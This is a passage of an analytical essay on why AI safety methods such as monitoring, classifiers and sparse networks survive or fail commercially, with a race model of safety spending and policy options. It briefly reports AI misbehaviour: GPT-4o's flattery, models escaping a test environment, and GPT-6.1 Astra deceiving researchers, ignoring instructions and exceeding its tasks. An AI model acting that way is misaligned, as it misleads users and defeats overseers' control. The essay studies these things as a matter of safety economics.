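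The reactor case also shows that volume does not always bring down costs. Light water reactors were built in large numbers, but electricity from new US plants still became more expensive. Their lead nevertheless made it harder for other designs to compete. For example, the US regulator wrote its general design criteria for water-cooled plants, so a company with a different type of reactor has to work out which criteria apply.

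### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) makes a version of this argument about AI research. An idea wins the *hardware lottery*, in Hooker's term, when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lacked a suitable chip for decades, until researchers began using graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for other purposes. Capsule networks, a later design for recognising images, ran badly on specialised AI chips. Hooker warns that such chips make it increasingly expensive for researchers to try anything unusual.

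*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Transformers spend most of their time multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, which GPUs do very well. That drew better tools and more investment, which made transformers more attractive still, until their success could look inevitable. The paper adds that this doesn't prove any alternative was better.

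Designing a special chip for a neglected architecture is rarely practical. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), GPUs are still the default for training models, and for running them when demand is low or varied, because they are flexible and have mature software. Tesla wound down Dojo, its own AI computing project, in 2025, and if Tesla couldn't justify the expense, a safety team is unlikely to get a chip for a model that nobody sells.

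Today's chips are a large part of the reason sparse networks cost so much, but even a purpose-built chip couldn't make them as efficient as dense ones. If such a chip cut the premium from 1,000 times to 50 times, bad luck in the hardware lottery would explain a factor of 20, but customers still wouldn't pay the remaining 50. Before blaming lock-in for a method's failure, its supporters should estimate what it would cost with the same help its rival had.

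### Which AI safety methods companies have kept

If deployment selects for safety methods that help sell the product or cost very little, methods that only provide assurance should be doing worse, and the record so far partly fits this prediction.

| Method | What customers get from it | Extra computing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | A model that follows instructions | Mostly a one-off cost | Standard in commercial assistants |
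| Classifiers that use a probe first | Little directly | About 1% | Developed for Anthropic's commercial models |
| Readable chain of thought | Better answers to hard problems | None, as long as the model needs it | Becoming less informative |
| OpenAI's safety monitoring | Little directly | About 20% | In use |
| Sparse networks | Nothing yet | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Small research models |

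Training on human ratings has survived best of the safety methods. People preferred InstructGPT to the raw GPT-3, so companies would want this training even if they didn't care about safety. But as a safety method becomes part of the product, a company can gradually start using it for something else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had started flattering people and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

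Readable reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models rely on it less. Its lack of extra cost and its benefit to the product should have protected it from competition. But a safety method that depends on a side effect of how a product is built lasts only until engineers find a better way to build it.

Some companies have also paid for protection that customers don't notice. OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest example, although fear of another incident may have mattered more than the expense after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had cut their overhead to about 1%. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed this level of protection and was applying it as a precaution.

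Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes another kind of assurance. Researchers examined the model's internal signals to see whether it was behaving well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. This does nothing for customers, but the company pays for it only once per model, so it is probably much easier to keep than a check that adds to the cost of every answer.

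Companies' safety frameworks, the rules they set themselves for dangerous models, can explicitly allow for pressure from competitors. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it had done so and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A manager has little reason to use that clause to avoid a 1% overhead, but more reason to use it to avoid a 20% overhead.

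Five methods aren't much evidence, and the expensive ones also tend to be the least developed, so the effect of cost is hard to separate from that of readiness. Still, OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's early classifiers show that companies will sometimes pay for assurance alone, though nobody has yet paid a premium close to that of a sparse network.

### What a race does to safety spending

The race model that Jensen and colleagues built helps explain when a company will pay. Its formulas for performance and safety say how much of each a developer gets from its computing. The race itself adds a prize, which a developer wins with a probability equal to its share of everyone's performance:

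chance of winning = own performance ÷ total performance

The prize is worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so each one's expected payoff is:

payoff = P(no disaster) × P(winning) − P(disaster) × d − cost of computing

Suppose two identical developers each use 80 units of computing for performance and 20 for safety, and each has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Performance and safety each rise with the square root of the computing used for them, and θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves, is 1. If one developer moves 20 units from performance to safety, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 93.6%, and the chance that both avoid one rises from 81% to 84.3%. But that developer's chance of winning falls from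 50% to 46.4%.

If this developer would lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0), its payoff before computing costs falls from 0.405 to 0.391, so it won't make the change. It gains only if d is more than about 0.43 (43% of the prize's value). Its rival gains either way, because the world is safer and the rival is more likely to win.

The rule that cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β also works in reverse. Above that threshold, and only above it, making computing more expensive for both developers increases safety. They lose some safety research, but they also build less capable systems, and the second effect is larger. (The example is exactly at the threshold, so there the price of computing makes no difference.)

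A government might try to improve safety by subsidising one developer's computing. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring safety as close to certain as the government likes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can be careful without falling behind. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely, since the favoured developer may use them to race harder.

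Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always the right choice. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, the government should subsidise the one that thinks it's hard. When their views are closer, subsidising the more cautious one often reduces safety. And if one developer is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its rival. The rival is more likely to skimp on safety under pressure, and a lead relieves some of that pressure.

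If greater capability makes safety moderately harder to achieve, the subsidy should usually go to the developer that is better at turning computing power into performance. If it makes safety much harder to achieve, giving no subsidy works best in the example that Jensen and colleagues plot.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of settings and reported the patterns that always held, but they did not prove these results mathematically. The model also assumes that developers can't enter or leave the race, that they buy only computing, and that the prize is the same size however capable the winning system is. The last assumption matters for the very large subsidy, because a developer that wants powerful AI for its own sake might keep racing after its competitors had given up.

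In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list directing computing towards beneficial AI as one option for governments, but warn that such policies can concentrate power. A subsidy big enough to end the race would do that, so the subsidy that works best in the model may be the hardest to justify politically.

### The case for deploying first, and two delays

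OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, its term for releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. The best argument for it is that release reveals rare failures that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. GPT-4o's flattery is a real example, since OpenAI's tests before release had looked good.

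A small release provides most of this information with much less harm. If the company gives the new model only 1% of its traffic for 30 days, there is a 95% chance of at least one case, and on average three people receive the bad advice instead of 300. Someone still has to notice those cases, and three may be far too many if the advice concerns biological weapons.

Revenue from deployment also funds safety research. A company that spends 2% of its $50 billion revenue on safety has $1 billion for research, while a more careful company that spends 20% of its $2 billion revenue has $400 million. However, the larger company will probably spend the money making its existing design safer, which adds to that design's lead over any rival design that would have been easier to verify.

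In 2026 two leading companies held back anyway. OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

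OpenAI found these problems without releasing the model, which weakens the claim that only customers can reveal a model's flaws. The cancellation also shows that tests can stop a launch even if they don't improve the product. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation, so it had plenty of new products to sell. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

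Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

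These decisions are evidence against the simple view that competition never lets a company slow down. They are weaker evidence that a company would pay for a more expensive architecture. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $1.5 billion in sales. A 20% overhead on $10 billion of computing a year would cost $2 billion in the first year and at least as much in every later year if the company keeps growing. Both companies also had leading models on sale while they waited. The evidence would be stronger if one of them held back a model while it was losing customers to a rival.

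### Giving the safer design its volume

If the safer design is expensive only because few people buy it, one way to increase demand is a *purchase commitment*, a binding promise to buy a product at an agreed price once it passes an agreed test. In 2009, for example, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to raise the price that makers of pneumococcal vaccine would get for supplying poor countries.

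The promise has to be binding, because a forecast, like the one Volvo gave Luminar, leaves the supplier with the loss if the orders don't come. It also has to last until the product can sell without help. The sponsor in Arthur's example stopped too soon, after ten buyers.

The cost of subsidizing a safety method until customers will pay its full price depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose a safety sensor costs $1,000 after 10,000 units, and ordinary customers will pay $500. At a learning rate of 20%, a sponsor has to subsidize about 76,000 more units, for a total of about $11 million. At 10%, it has to subsidize about 946,000 units, for about $79 million. A sponsor should therefore commit in stages and check the learning rate before paying for later stages.

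Purchase commitments suit products whose cost falls as orders grow, such as sensors. They can also help with software that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, because more buyers share the development cost. They would have done little to lower the cost of formal verification, which fell mainly because AI in general improved. They also can't remove the hardware limits on sparse networks.

Shared standards can help a safer design without anyone promising to buy it. Suppose adapting a monitoring program to each AI company's systems costs $2 million, or $10 million for five companies. If the companies agree on a common format for recording what their agents do, the supplier might pay $2 million once and $200,000 per customer, or $3 million in all.

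A standard can also preserve an old choice for a long time. Puffert traces the usual railway gauge to George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle, and says that most engineers since have favoured a wider one. Railways never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. AI companies also replace chips, software and models at different times, so it's safer to standardise the connection between a model and its monitor than the monitoring method. A 2025 standard that required monitors to rely on the chain of thought would already need revising.

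Mandates deal with competitors that refuse to spend money on safety. In the race example, a developer that moved 20 units of computing to safety lost out if d was 0. If a law makes both developers move 20 units, each keeps its 50% chance of winning, and the chance of no disaster rises to 87.7%. Each developer's payoff before computing costs rises from 0.405 to 0.438, so both should welcome the rule even though neither would follow it alone. This works only if the law reaches every serious competitor and inspectors can tell whether the money was spent on safety.

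The regulator could require lidar in every car, which would guarantee sales for lidar makers but also keep lidar in cars even if something better came along. Performance requirements like China's avoid that problem, but they won't increase lidar sales if camera-only cars pass the tests.

A regulator that cares about verifiability could require every maker of driverless cars to report how often its software fails to detect a pedestrian, measured separately from how well the car drives. Waymo can measure this because it has a separate perception network, while Tesla would have to change its software or find another way to get the figure. The rule would give Tesla a reason to build a more verifiable system without requiring particular sensors.
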